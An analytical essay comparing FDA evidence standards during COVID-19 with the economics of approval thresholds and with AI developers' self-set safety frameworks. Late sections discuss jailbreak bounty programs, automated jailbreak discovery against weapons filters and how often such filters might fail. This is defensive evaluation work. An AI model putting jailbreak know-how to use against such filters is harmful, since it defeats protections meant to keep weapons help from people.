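Political pressure may have influenced the FDA's decision. President Trump said on March 19 that the drug could be a "game changer", and two days later he demanded its immediate use. A 2022 report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, described the private lobbying. Mehmet Oz, a doctor with a television show, praised the French study in emails to White House officials, and one of those officials forwarded such an email to the FDA's commissioner, Stephen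 Hahn, on the day of the authorization. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the agency would have refused without the pressure.

The authorization may even have been a way to limit access to hydroxychloroquine. Rick Bright, who headed the office that requested it, later filed a whistleblower complaint. Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Said To Have Guided Hydroxychloroquine EUA In 'Brokered Compromise'* reports that Bright claimed Hahn had wanted to distribute the drug to pharmacies nationwide. He credited Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's head of drugs, with helping to avoid a broader access program. HHS answered that Bright had requested the authorization himself, as WHYY's *Whistleblower* reports, and Bright said he had insisted on restricting it to certain patients.

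Woodcock's successor, Patrizia Cavazzoni, defended the decision at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). She said that patients were dying and that doctors had no standard treatment and expected no other therapy soon.

The events of that summer are better evidence about pressure. Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, and a volunteer aide, Steven Hatfill, campaigned to get the authorization back. Hatfill drafted a new request and passed it to a Detroit hospital system, which submitted it under its own name. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that Navarro had pressured him inappropriately. In The Hill's *House panel details Trump pressure on FDA for discredited COVID treatment, vaccines*, Navarro replied that the panel had wrongly portrayed the drug as dangerous.

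The FDA rejected the request in August. The legal standard was the same as in March and the pressure was at least as strong, but the agency could now cite a large randomized trial.

### Convalescent plasma

Plasma, the liquid part of blood, usually contains antibodies against an infection after someone recovers from it, and doctors have been giving such plasma to sick people for more than a century. Hahn told the subcommittee that the FDA had struggled to persuade academic researchers to run randomized trials of it for COVID-19. The agency instead set up an access program with the Mayo Clinic in April 2020, and by mid-August the program had enrolled more than 90,000 patients. The RECOVERY trial, with about an eighth as many patients, later settled whether plasma helped most people hospitalized with COVID-19.

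The Mayo program had no untreated group. FDA and Mayo researchers tried to get around this by comparing patients who happened to receive plasma rich in antibodies with those who happened to receive weaker plasma. If antibodies help, patients who get more of them should do better. The staff review behind the authorization, the FDA's *Clinical Memorandum* (2020), gives the deaths within seven days:

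| Patients | Weaker plasma | Richer plasma |
|---|---|---|
| All | No difference in survival | No difference in survival |
| Not on a ventilator | 14% | 11% |
| Not on a ventilator, under 80, treated within three days of diagnosis | 11.3% | 6.3% |

If the antibody level made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the last row would arise by chance about 8 times in 10,000. But that calculation assumes the researchers chose the group in advance. They didn't, whereas even CureVac had planned its age groups.

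Two randomized trials had also reported by then, one in Wuhan and one in the Netherlands. Both had stopped early with about 100 patients or fewer, and neither found a significant benefit on its main outcome. The reviewer concluded that plasma met the "may be effective" test but warned that definitive evidence would need to come from randomized trials.

The main evidence was that patients given plasma with more antibodies survived more often than those given plasma with fewer, yet the FDA authorized both kinds. The reviewer argued that the link between dose and survival suggested that antibodies were the active ingredient, so weaker plasma might help too. That is a defensible reading of "may be effective", but it's hard to see what plasma the standard would have excluded under that reading.

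Hahn made a much stronger claim to the public at a White House briefing on August 23, saying that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. This could not be right, because even in the most favorable group only about 11 in 100 patients given weaker plasma died within the week, and richer plasma was associated with about 5 fewer deaths per 100. Hahn had taken a relative difference between two kinds of plasma, 35% in one version of the analysis, and presented it as the share of all patients saved. He admitted the mistake the next day, writing that the criticism was "entirely justified", according to PBS's *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus* (2020). The Los Angeles Times' *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on virus* (2020) noted that the figure was not in the agency's authorization letter.

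The timing also looked bad. The FDA had been preparing to authorize plasma in the second week of August, but it decided to gather more data after officials at the National Institutes of Health judged the existing data too weak. Trump reportedly wanted the authorization by August 21, before the Republican convention. On August 22 he accused the FDA on Twitter of stalling, and the agency issued the authorization the next morning. Hahn denied that anyone had pressured the agency, but *FDA commissioner defends authorization of convalescent plasma* (Hoffman and Fox, 2020) quotes Trump telling reporters that "we broke the logjam".

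RECOVERY's full plasma results, published in 2021, compared about 5,800 patients given plasma with a similar number on usual care, and 24% died in each group. *Convalescent plasma for hospitalized patients with COVID-19* reported another trial and pooled results from 15,301 patients in trials of antibody-rich plasma. In the pooled results, the risk of death was 3% lower with plasma (range 8% lower to 2% higher). In the trial it reported, 33.4% of the plasma patients had serious adverse events, compared with 26.4% of the others.

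The FDA narrowed its emergency authorization of plasma in stages. In February 2021 it stopped allowing plasma with low antibody levels and stressed early treatment. That December, *Clinical Memorandum* (Villa, 2021) reviewed the new trials for the agency and recommended limiting plasma to people with weakened immune systems, for whom the evidence looked better. The FDA did so the next day, 16 months after the original authorization. It licensed plasma for those patients in December 2024 and revoked the emergency authorization the following August because it was no longer needed (FDA, 2025). Unlike hydroxychloroquine, plasma was useful for some patients, but the FDA had originally authorized it for far too many people.

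### A loose standard or political pressure?

The loose standard explains the authorization of convalescent plasma better than political pressure does, although both contributed. Mezher (2020) wrote in *Lawmakers, experts raise questions after convalescent plasma EUA* that plasma appeared to meet the statutory test. FDA officials were also leaning toward authorizing it before Trump's deadline. Pressure probably affected the date and certainly affected the announcement, but officials didn't have to break a rule to authorize plasma.

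Suppose the FDA had announced in March 2020 that it would authorize a treatment for hospital patients only after a randomized trial showed fewer deaths or faster recovery. Neither product would have met that standard. An answer on hydroxychloroquine would have taken about ten weeks. That wait seems acceptable now, but nobody knew in March that a trial would report so quickly, and a drug that worked could have saved many lives in that time.

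Congress had reasons for making the test loose. Marks told the National Academies workshop that Congress wrote the law for disasters potentially more destructive than COVID-19, such as chemical warfare, when a randomized trial might be impossible. He wanted only "minor redecoration" of the system. Joshua Sharfstein, the moderator, asked whether the FDA should set a minimum standard of data for treatments. Cavazzoni replied by defending the hydroxychloroquine decision in its context and stressed that the agency had revoked it when better data came in.

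A stricter standard would not have created good trials by itself. Emer Cooke, head of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), told the same workshop that emergency procedures had worked better for vaccines than for treatments, mainly because the vaccine trials were better. Cavazzoni said few of the many treatment trials around the world had produced data regulators could act on.

### The White House and the vaccine terms

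The same White House put pressure on the vaccine terms, but they stayed in place. According to Hahn, the FDA settled on two months of median follow-up in the summer of 2020 and told manufacturers informally while they were designing their large trials. In September it sent a formal version to HHS and the White House for approval. By then it was becoming clear that the follow-up period would push any authorization past the presidential election on November 3.

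The Select Subcommittee found that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, was among the officials who objected to the two months. On September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. Hahn resisted changes, partly because he thought the press would report them and the public would then trust the vaccines less. Marks wrote to him on September 29 that the uncertainty was causing more problems than a decision either way would.

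The FDA was already preparing briefing papers for its advisory committee, and the draft had an appendix summarizing the advice it had given manufacturers. The appendix's wording on follow-up matched the blocked guidance. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but didn't ask for permission, and the agency published them on October 6. Later that day Meadows called to say that the formal guidance was approved, and Trump described it as "another political hit job".

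By October, blocking the guidance could achieve little. The companies had designed their trials with two months of follow-up in mind, and in September nine of them had publicly pledged to apply only after a large trial had shown safety and efficacy. An administration that wanted a vaccine authorized before the election needed a company willing to apply. Publishing the guidance still mattered because it was nonbinding, and if it had stayed unpublished, the FDA could have accepted a shorter follow-up without outsiders noticing.

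In December, according to press reports, Meadows told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize Pfizer's vaccine by the end of December 11. The agency authorized it that day. But Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the FDA would authorize the vaccine, which had easily met the published requirements, so the threat could hardly have affected more than the hour of the authorization. Hahn later said that making the FDA independent of HHS deserved serious consideration, because he thought it was a problem that others could reverse the agency's scientific decisions.

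### Europe had a different bar

The EMA weighed each vaccine's benefits and risks as a whole and was willing to consider one that fell below the FDA's 50% minimum for efficacy. CureVac's vaccine, with 48% efficacy, might therefore have had a chance in Europe that it would not have had under the FDA's terms. CureVac withdrew its application in October 2021, before the EMA reached a decision.

Europe's main tool was the conditional marketing authorization, which lets a company apply with less data than usual if the benefits still outweigh the risks, and supply the rest later. Under the European approach, the agency would not have had to reject a vaccine for narrowly missing a round number. But a company could not know as precisely what would count as success, and outsiders would have found it harder to tell whether the agency had lowered its standard. Cooke said that regulators in many countries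 had struggled to decide when they had "enough data".

The FDA was stricter in some respects, but the World Health Organization's proposed criteria, which Marks sent Hahn during the September dispute, asked for more safety data than the FDA did. An external judge can publish a clear bar without proof that it's the right one.

### The bar after the emergency

In 2023 the FDA revised its guidance on COVID-19 vaccines and dropped the fixed efficacy figure. This was sensible, because by then most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection, which changes what an efficacy percentage means. If existing immunity cuts a person's risk by 60% and a new dose raises that protection to 76%, the risk falls from 40% of its original level to 24%. A placebo trial would measure this as an efficacy of only 40%, so the dose would fail the 2020 test even though the person ended up well protected.

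A more contentious change followed in May 2025, when Vinay Prasad, the new head of the FDA's vaccine center, and Martin Makary, the commissioner, set out a new policy in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For people over 65 or with a condition that raised their risk, antibody results would generally still be enough. For healthy younger people, the agency expected new randomized trials against a placebo. Prasad and Makary argued that nobody knew how much another dose helped a healthy person who had already had several doses or infections.

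That is a fair question, and antibody levels alone can't answer it. Critics objected that the virus could change before a large trial finished, and that it was wrong to give people a placebo when a vaccine was available. The ethical objection seems weaker for people at low risk, because the benefit to them was in doubt. The practical objection is harder to answer, because a standard can amount to a refusal, even unintentionally, if meeting it takes longer than the product stays current.

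Several companies with other products complained in 2025 and 2026 that the FDA had changed standards after agreeing to them:

- **Replimune** had tested a melanoma treatment in a trial with no comparison group. When the FDA rejected it in July 2025, the company said that reviewers had not raised their objections earlier in the process. The FDA's answer was that the trial was not adequate and well controlled, and that its patients were too varied for anyone to interpret the results.
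- **uniQure** had a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. It said in November 2025 that the FDA no longer accepted its plan to compare treated patients with outside data on untreated ones. The agency's position, as the company reported it in December, was that this comparison was unlikely to provide the main evidence for approval.
- **Moderna** had compared its new flu vaccine with a standard-dose shot. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review the application, and Moderna said that the agency had called this comparison acceptable in 2024. HHS answered that the FDA had advised a stronger comparison vaccine for older people. The agency agreed to a review about a week later, after Moderna revised its application.

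The FDA's scientific objections in these cases are reasonable, since comparisons without randomization had misled people about plasma. But a company that runs a trial for years needs to hear the objection before it starts, and a standard is hardly pre-specified if the regulator can revise it after the results. Much of the advice was private, so outsiders also had trouble working out who was right. The FDA and Moderna could both cite the same advice from 2024, because the FDA had recommended a stronger comparison but had not required it.

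A vague standard was the main reason the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and authorized plasma too broadly. Pressure was to blame for the exaggerated plasma announcement and the delayed vaccine guidance, and probably for the announcement's timing. The restrictions on both treatments and the 2023 revision were reasonable responses to new facts, although the FDA took too long to restrict plasma. The 2025 demand for trials in healthy people also had a reasonable scientific basis, but the FDA's disputes with companies are harder to excuse where it had the same facts when it gave its original advice.

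## Why does it matter who sets the bar?

Clinical trials are expensive, so a company runs one only if it thinks the product has a good enough chance of passing. The bar affects which products companies test, as well as which ones they get to sell. Economists have built a theory of approval on this idea, mostly with drugs in mind, and it explains fairly precisely what goes wrong when companies set their own bars.

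The theory began with a puzzle about the 5% significance level that drug regulators usually rely on, which limits how often a useless drug can pass a trial by luck. Critics commonly call the figure arbitrary, as Kennedy-Shaffer notes in *When the Alpha is the Omega* (2017). Tetenov shows in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014) that it is hard to defend as a balance between false approvals and false refusals. To justify it, a regulator that cared only about how often each mistake happened would have to consider a false approval 19 times as bad as a false refusal. If the regulator also cared about the size of each mistake, that factor would have to be 102.

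Tetenov's own explanation is that a strict test deters people from testing bad ideas. Good ideas are scarce, but anyone can come up with thousands of bad ones, and people will pay to test them if a lucky pass is likely and valuable enough.

### The price of a lucky pass

Suppose a company knows that its drug doesn't work. If a trial costs C, approval is worth B, and a useless drug passes with probability p, the company's expected profit from running the trial is

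p × B − C.

The trial is worth running if the chance of approval is greater than the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of final-stage trials at $50 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, the chance of approval has to be above 5%.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Expected profit from testing it |
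|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$45 million |
| 2.5% | −$25 million |
| 5% | $0 |
| 10% | +$50 million |
| 50% | +$450 million |

A company whose drug works and has an 80% chance of passing can expect to make $750 million on the same terms. A strict test can therefore deter the first company but not the second.

The quality of approved drugs changes abruptly at the break-even rate. Suppose there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one. If 4% of useless drugs would pass the test, no company tests them, and every approved drug works. If 6% would pass, companies test all 20. On average, 1.2 useless drugs then pass for every 0.8 effective ones, so 60% of approved drugs are useless even though the test is only slightly less accurate.

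The break-even rate also depends on how much the drug would earn. The FDA typically expects two successful trials, and Bates and colleagues calculate that a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. At that rate, a company has no financial reason to test a drug it knows is useless unless approval is worth more than $80 billion. But the agency approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial succeeded and another failed. If one success in two trials were always enough, about 4.9% of useless drugs would pass, and a company with a useless drug that would be worth $10 billion if approved could expect to make $444 million by testing it.

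A bar can also be too strict. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models companies that choose how many patients to enroll, and counts effective drugs that nobody tests as errors too. In this model, a stricter test keeps out weak drugs but also discourages companies from testing effective drugs that would earn little, such as treatments for rare diseases. Tetenov proves that a regulator who expects some good proposals should set the bar slightly below the level that would deter all harmful ones. This lets a few slightly harmful products through but gives every good one a better chance of approval.

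### When the company picks the rate

This deterrent works only if someone other than the company chooses p. In the example, each extra percentage point of p is worth $10 million to a company with a useless drug, so the company would set p at 100% if it could. It would then have no reason to run the trial and could save the $50 million. If customers insisted on a trial, it would still prefer a 50% false-pass rate to a 5% one.

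A company with a good drug would also prefer an easier test, since a 20% chance of failing costs it $200 million on average. A company's choice of an easy bar is therefore little evidence of whether its drug is good or bad. When a regulator sets a strict bar, a company's decision to run a trial is evidence that it believes in its drug, because it wouldn't pay for the trial otherwise.

The formula also shows that cheap tests are poor deterrents. If a test costs $1 million and passing is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate must be below 0.1% to discourage a bluff. AI developers have usually paid to train a model before they run the final safety tests, and those tests probably cost little compared with what a release is worth. So even if an outsider sets the bar, the cost of testing is unlikely to deter AI developers the way it deters drug companies.

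### Evidence that arrives over time

So far, the company has only had to decide whether to run a trial of fixed size. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) considers a company that collects evidence gradually and can stop at any point. Everyone sees the results and updates their estimate of the probability that the product is good. The company pays for the research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

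Suppose that approving a good product brings the public 1 unit of benefit and approving a bad one does 3 units of harm. A regulator who had to decide immediately would approve once the probability that the product was good reached 75%, where the expected benefit equals the expected harm. Suppose also that 30 of every 100 products are good and that research is free and instant.

If the regulator can only accept or reject a single request, the company researches each product until the probability that it is good reaches 75%, then asks for approval. It gives up only when the evidence proves a product is bad. All 30 good products eventually reach 75%, but so do 10 bad ones, since a quarter of the products at that level are bad. The public gains 30 from the good products and loses 30 from the bad ones. The company hasn't hidden or falsified anything, but because it chooses when to stop, it gets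 the whole benefit of the research.

If the regulator can instead commit to a standard before the research starts, it will demand near certainty when research is free. Only the 30 good products pass, and the public gains 30.

In practice, research costs money and delay costs both sides. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements under these conditions:

- **The company makes one take-it-or-leave-it request.** It stops at 75%, as before.
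- **The regulator can keep asking for more evidence.** It demands more than 75% because it doesn't pay for the research. The company, facing a harder task, gives up on doubtful products sooner.
- **The regulator commits to a standard in advance.** It chooses a level between the other two, because a more lenient standard persuades the company to keep going after a bad result.

The regulator and the company both do better when the standard of evidence is fixed in advance than when the regulator can always ask for more. This gives some theoretical support to complaints like uniQure's in 2025 that the FDA had changed what evidence it would accept.

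Henry and Ottaviani match the three arrangements to periods in American history. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could refuse to endorse a drug but couldn't demand more research. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent had killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. The FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more data. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress amended the law to let the FDA set standards in advance.

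In all three arrangements, someone other than the company can still reject a product. If the company also makes the final decision, it prefers a standard of zero, because it gains from approval whatever the evidence shows. It would release all 100 products untested, for a public gain of 30 and a loss of 210.

Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, society does best under the take-it-or-leave-it arrangement. The regulator ignores the company's costs and profits and so demands too much evidence, which leads the company to abandon products that might have been good. But in this result, a dollar of company profit counts the same as a dollar of public benefit. The result also supports letting the company decide only when to ask for approval, and the regulator can still refuse.

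### Testing until the result is favorable

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator sees all the data and interprets it correctly, so a company can exploit its rules but can't mislead it. Ordinary significance tests are easier to abuse. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) describes how this happens through optional stopping, where researchers end a trial early because the results look good, and optional continuation, where they add data because the results are promising but not conclusive.

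Suppose a useless product has a 5% chance of passing at the planned end of a trial. If the company also checks earlier and stops at the first passing result, every trial that would have passed at the end still passes, and so do trials in which the product passed an early check by luck and then faded. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of a false pass rises to about 13%. In the earlier example, this turns a break-even bluff into one with an expected profit of about $80 million.

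Checking results more often raises the risk of a false positive. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that with unlimited data, a researcher who stops the first time an ordinary test passes can reach a false-positive rate of 100%. Repeated checking is also a problem with limited data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which nothing had any effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The ordinary test gave far too many false positives, while a test designed for repeated checking kept the rate below 5%.

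Repeating an entire trial is much less of a problem. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, points out that if one full-price attempt loses money on average, repeated attempts do too. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, reach a similar conclusion about studies that test several claims at once. The standard doesn't need to be stricter if each extra test adds its full share to the cost, but it does if the extra tests are free, as they almost are when a company checks data it already has.

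A company can solve much of this problem without an outside judge. Before the trial, it can write down when it will check the data, what result will count as a pass at each check, and when it will stop for good. If it follows the plan, useless products pass only as often as the plan allows. It could still break the plan, but other people can catch it if it has published the plan and reports its data.

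However, publishing a plan does not make the bar a good one. A company could announce a test that half of all useless products would pass, follow it exactly, and still release many useless products.

The plan doesn't have to limit the number of checks if the company uses an e-value, a betting score like the one ter Schure and Grünwald applied to the vaccine trials. With a target score of 20, at most 1 useless product in 20 will ever pass. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), this method reduces statistical power, so good products need more data to pass.

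Bates and colleagues would cap a company's profit at the cost of its trial multiplied by this score. A $50 million trial with a score of 11 would allow up to $550 million in profit. CureVac's vaccine scored about 11 after the adjustment for unequal follow-up. A useless product's score averages at most 1, so testing it can't be expected to make money.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the scheme to companies that stop testing whenever they like. For example, a regulator could allow $500 million in profit when the score first reaches 20 and another $2.5 billion when it reaches 100. The most a useless product could earn on average is $500 million/20 plus $2.5 billion/100, or $50 million, which only covers the cost of entry. However, somebody outside the company would have to enforce the limits, and the FDA has no control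 over drug profits.

A regulator wants to know how many useless products will get through, and unreported checks increase that number. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes that optional stopping is a problem. It argues that a researcher who reports only the final sample is making a claim about that sample alone, and that the error rate for this narrower claim is correct. That may be a fair account of the researcher's claim, but the regulator still has to consider the useless products that get through. Michaillat and McCloskey, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, suggest assuming that researchers will manipulate their results and making the test strict enough to compensate.

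### What the models assume

Tetenov assumes that the regulator knows what a trial costs and what approval is worth, as do Hossain and colleagues. But the estimates of final-stage trial costs that Bates and colleagues collect range from $20 million in direct costs to $314 million including the cost of tying up the money. For a drug worth $1 billion, the break-even rate could therefore be from 2% to about 31%. Tetenov calculates a rate of about 15% for an average trial in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), but 2.7% in a later lecture for the tenth of drugs with the highest sales. The profit limits that Bates and colleagues propose are less sensitive to this problem because the regulator needs to know only the trial's cost.

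The simplest models also assume that the company knows whether its product works, which it seldom does. Tetenov shows that the deterrent can still work despite this uncertainty, but not when the company's possible gains are lopsided. Suppose a product would earn its maker $1 billion if it is good, $100 million if it makes no difference and nothing if it is harmful, and that a trial costs $50 million. Because the possible payoff is so large, a company that thinks its product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being good can still expect to make $34 million from testing it, even under a bar that would deter a company certain its product made no difference. The public, which loses as much from a harmful product as it gains from a good one, should expect to lose.

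All of these models also need a measurable outcome, because someone has to know how often a useless product would pass. That is easy enough to calculate when a trial counts cases of COVID-19, but many of the dangers that AI developers test for have no comparable count.

Finally, the regulator in these models loses when it approves a bad product. A real regulator might gain from approval, or answer to someone who does, as the FDA answered to a White House that wanted good news before the 2020 election. Such a regulator might set about the same bar as the company would.

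### The case for letting developers judge

Developers usually know their products better than any regulator does. Tetenov assumes this, and his regulator sets a strict bar because it makes companies act on what they know. Developers' expertise is a more convincing reason to let them help choose the test than to let them set the bar. An outsider who doesn't understand a product may measure the wrong thing, and then even a strict standard wouldn't protect anyone.

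Developers may also pay for their mistakes through lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose a company would make $1 billion from a harmful product but has a 50% chance of having to pay $3 billion in damages. It would expect to lose $500 million, so it wouldn't release the product even if it needed no one else's approval. If the chance of paying fell to 20%, it would expect to make $400 million and would release it. Liability can replace outside approval only if the harm is likely to be traced to the company and the company can afford the damages. Liability is weakest for the worst disasters, where the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

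Liability can also discourage useful products. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability with requiring approval in advance and with withdrawing products later. They conclude that the law should shield companies from liability when their activities bring large benefits to other people, and use liability to curb excessive experimentation when those benefits are small. Henry and Ottaviani note that drug companies are already largely safe from liability unless they have misrepresented their evidence.

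There is a real risk that an outside judge will be too cautious, as work by Hossain and colleagues and by Henry and Ottaviani suggests. Some economists have called for much looser drug standards that would let 1% to 30% of ineffective drugs pass, depending on the disease. Bates and colleagues object that this calculation assumes the supply of drugs would stay the same. Under a 30% rule, a $50 million trial of a useless drug would be worth running if approval were worth more than about $167 million, so companies would have good reason to revive candidates they had abandoned.

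## What bars have AI developers set for themselves?

An AI developer that writes its own safety framework is like a drug company that chooses its own false-pass rate. The leading developers have mostly not chosen such a rate. Their frameworks describe dangers in some detail but rarely specify a test result that would cross a threshold. xAI had the clearest numbers but removed them in June 2026.

In December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, from April 15, 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April 17, 2026.

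### Help with biological weapons

All three companies worry that a model could help people with little expertise or money make a biological weapon. The table compares what they have published about this risk, and none of its entries is a number.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability threshold** | Description: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Description: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Description (version 3.0 wording): helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
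| **Tests named** | Absent | Description: automated tests, then "deep dives" such as laboratory studies | Description: early-warning evaluations |
| **Result that counts as crossing** | Absent | Absent: OpenAI sets scores internally | Absent: Google DeepMind sets scores internally |
| **Safeguard required** | Description: filters, access controls, monitoring, security | Description: protection against misuse before release, plus security | Description: limits on misuse, plus security |
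| **Sufficiency criterion** | Description: a "strong argument" that serious harm is not significantly more likely | Description: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Description: the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| **Who can change the document** | The board, on a proposal from the same two officers | The company | The company |

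The thresholds differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT. If it compared each model with the best one already on the market, a series of small steps could add up to a large danger without any single release crossing the threshold. This would be similar to the bio-creep that worried Fink at the FDA, in which efficacy slowly falls.

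Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, is more exposed to this problem. Its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and a model can't do that if a competitor's model already enables the same attack.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds for new kinds of weapons. Anthropic's threshold, which it rewrote in May 2026, covers a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 or worse. The company assumes the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and compares the model's help with what the best AI of 2023 could offer. OpenAI's threshold, called Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory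 equipment.

These are careful descriptions, but the frameworks attach no pass mark to them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set some pass marks in advance, but their frameworks don't include them. OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicators", scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. A high score leads to closer study, and the internal safety group then weighs all the evidence. Google DeepMind has similar alert levels for its early-warning tests. It describes these tests as the core of broader assessments, which end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Choosing the scores before testing probably makes staff more honest with themselves, but outsiders can't check the scores because they haven't seen them.

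A company can also act before it has proof of danger. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for hacking. This standard requires much less evidence than demonstrating a danger, so a developer that applies it honestly should strengthen its safeguards early.

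### When is a safeguard good enough?

For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve what it calls its ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). These include:

- filters that screen conversations for weapons-related content, with exemptions for trusted users;
- rewards for people who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around the filters;
- security controls against theft of the model.

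Anthropic's filters must be at least as robust as the first ones it used. The company can check this by trying the same attacks on both, so the requirement sets a real minimum. But a filter can be better than the first ones and still be too weak.

Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry than it promises to take. For the higher biological threshold, it recommends that the industry's security reach roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organization. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to biological threats.

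None of the three companies has published how often a safeguard may fail. OpenAI does quantify severe harm, defining it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

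That objection seems right. Suppose a filter stops 99% of serious attempts to get help with a weapon. On average, it would let through one attempt every ten years if there were 10 a year, but 100 every year if there were 10,000. A developer would need to state how many failures it would accept, and roughly how many attempts it expects, before anyone could judge whether 99% is enough.

Google DeepMind's latest revision of its safety framework leaves the same question open. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, approves of the stricter security standard and new "tracked" capability levels. But it finds the new governance section thin and concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

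Anthropic came closer to a pre-specified test when it set a goal for its own testers in February 2026. The goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, a method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that would match or beat the hundreds of people in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it built an automated system, compared it with reward programs the company had run from April to September, and completed the goal on October 6.

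Anthropic named the comparison and the deadline before it had any results. Most of these documents don't specify both in advance. But Anthropic also graded itself, and its criterion, whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", leaves plenty of room for judgment. The goal concerns how well Anthropic searches for weaknesses, so a company could meet it without having a rule for how many jailbreaks are too many.

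### AI that speeds up AI research

Numbers are more common in the thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The worry is that such models could improve their successors so quickly that nobody has time to assess the dangers.

| Developer | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | Description, with a number for cost |
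| Anthropic | AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation | Number |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Description |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Description or number |
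| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could fully automate any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost | Description |

In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

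The thresholds differ a good deal between companies. A developer that tripled its pace would exceed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold speedup, although it might already have crossed OpenAI's lower threshold. Neither company explains why its figure is right. The FDA couldn't show a calculation for its 50% figure either, but it applied that figure to every vaccine maker.

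A numerical bar also doesn't help much unless people agree on how to measure it, and AI progress has no standard unit. Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models would have improved without significant help from AI. It also has to compare the current pace with the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It then has to judge whether automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly explains a substantial part of the difference.

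Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February 2026. In April, it clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July, it considered a case in which progress would have slowed to half its former rate, but help from AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

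In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock market filing that contains the decision. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. According to a document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold itself.

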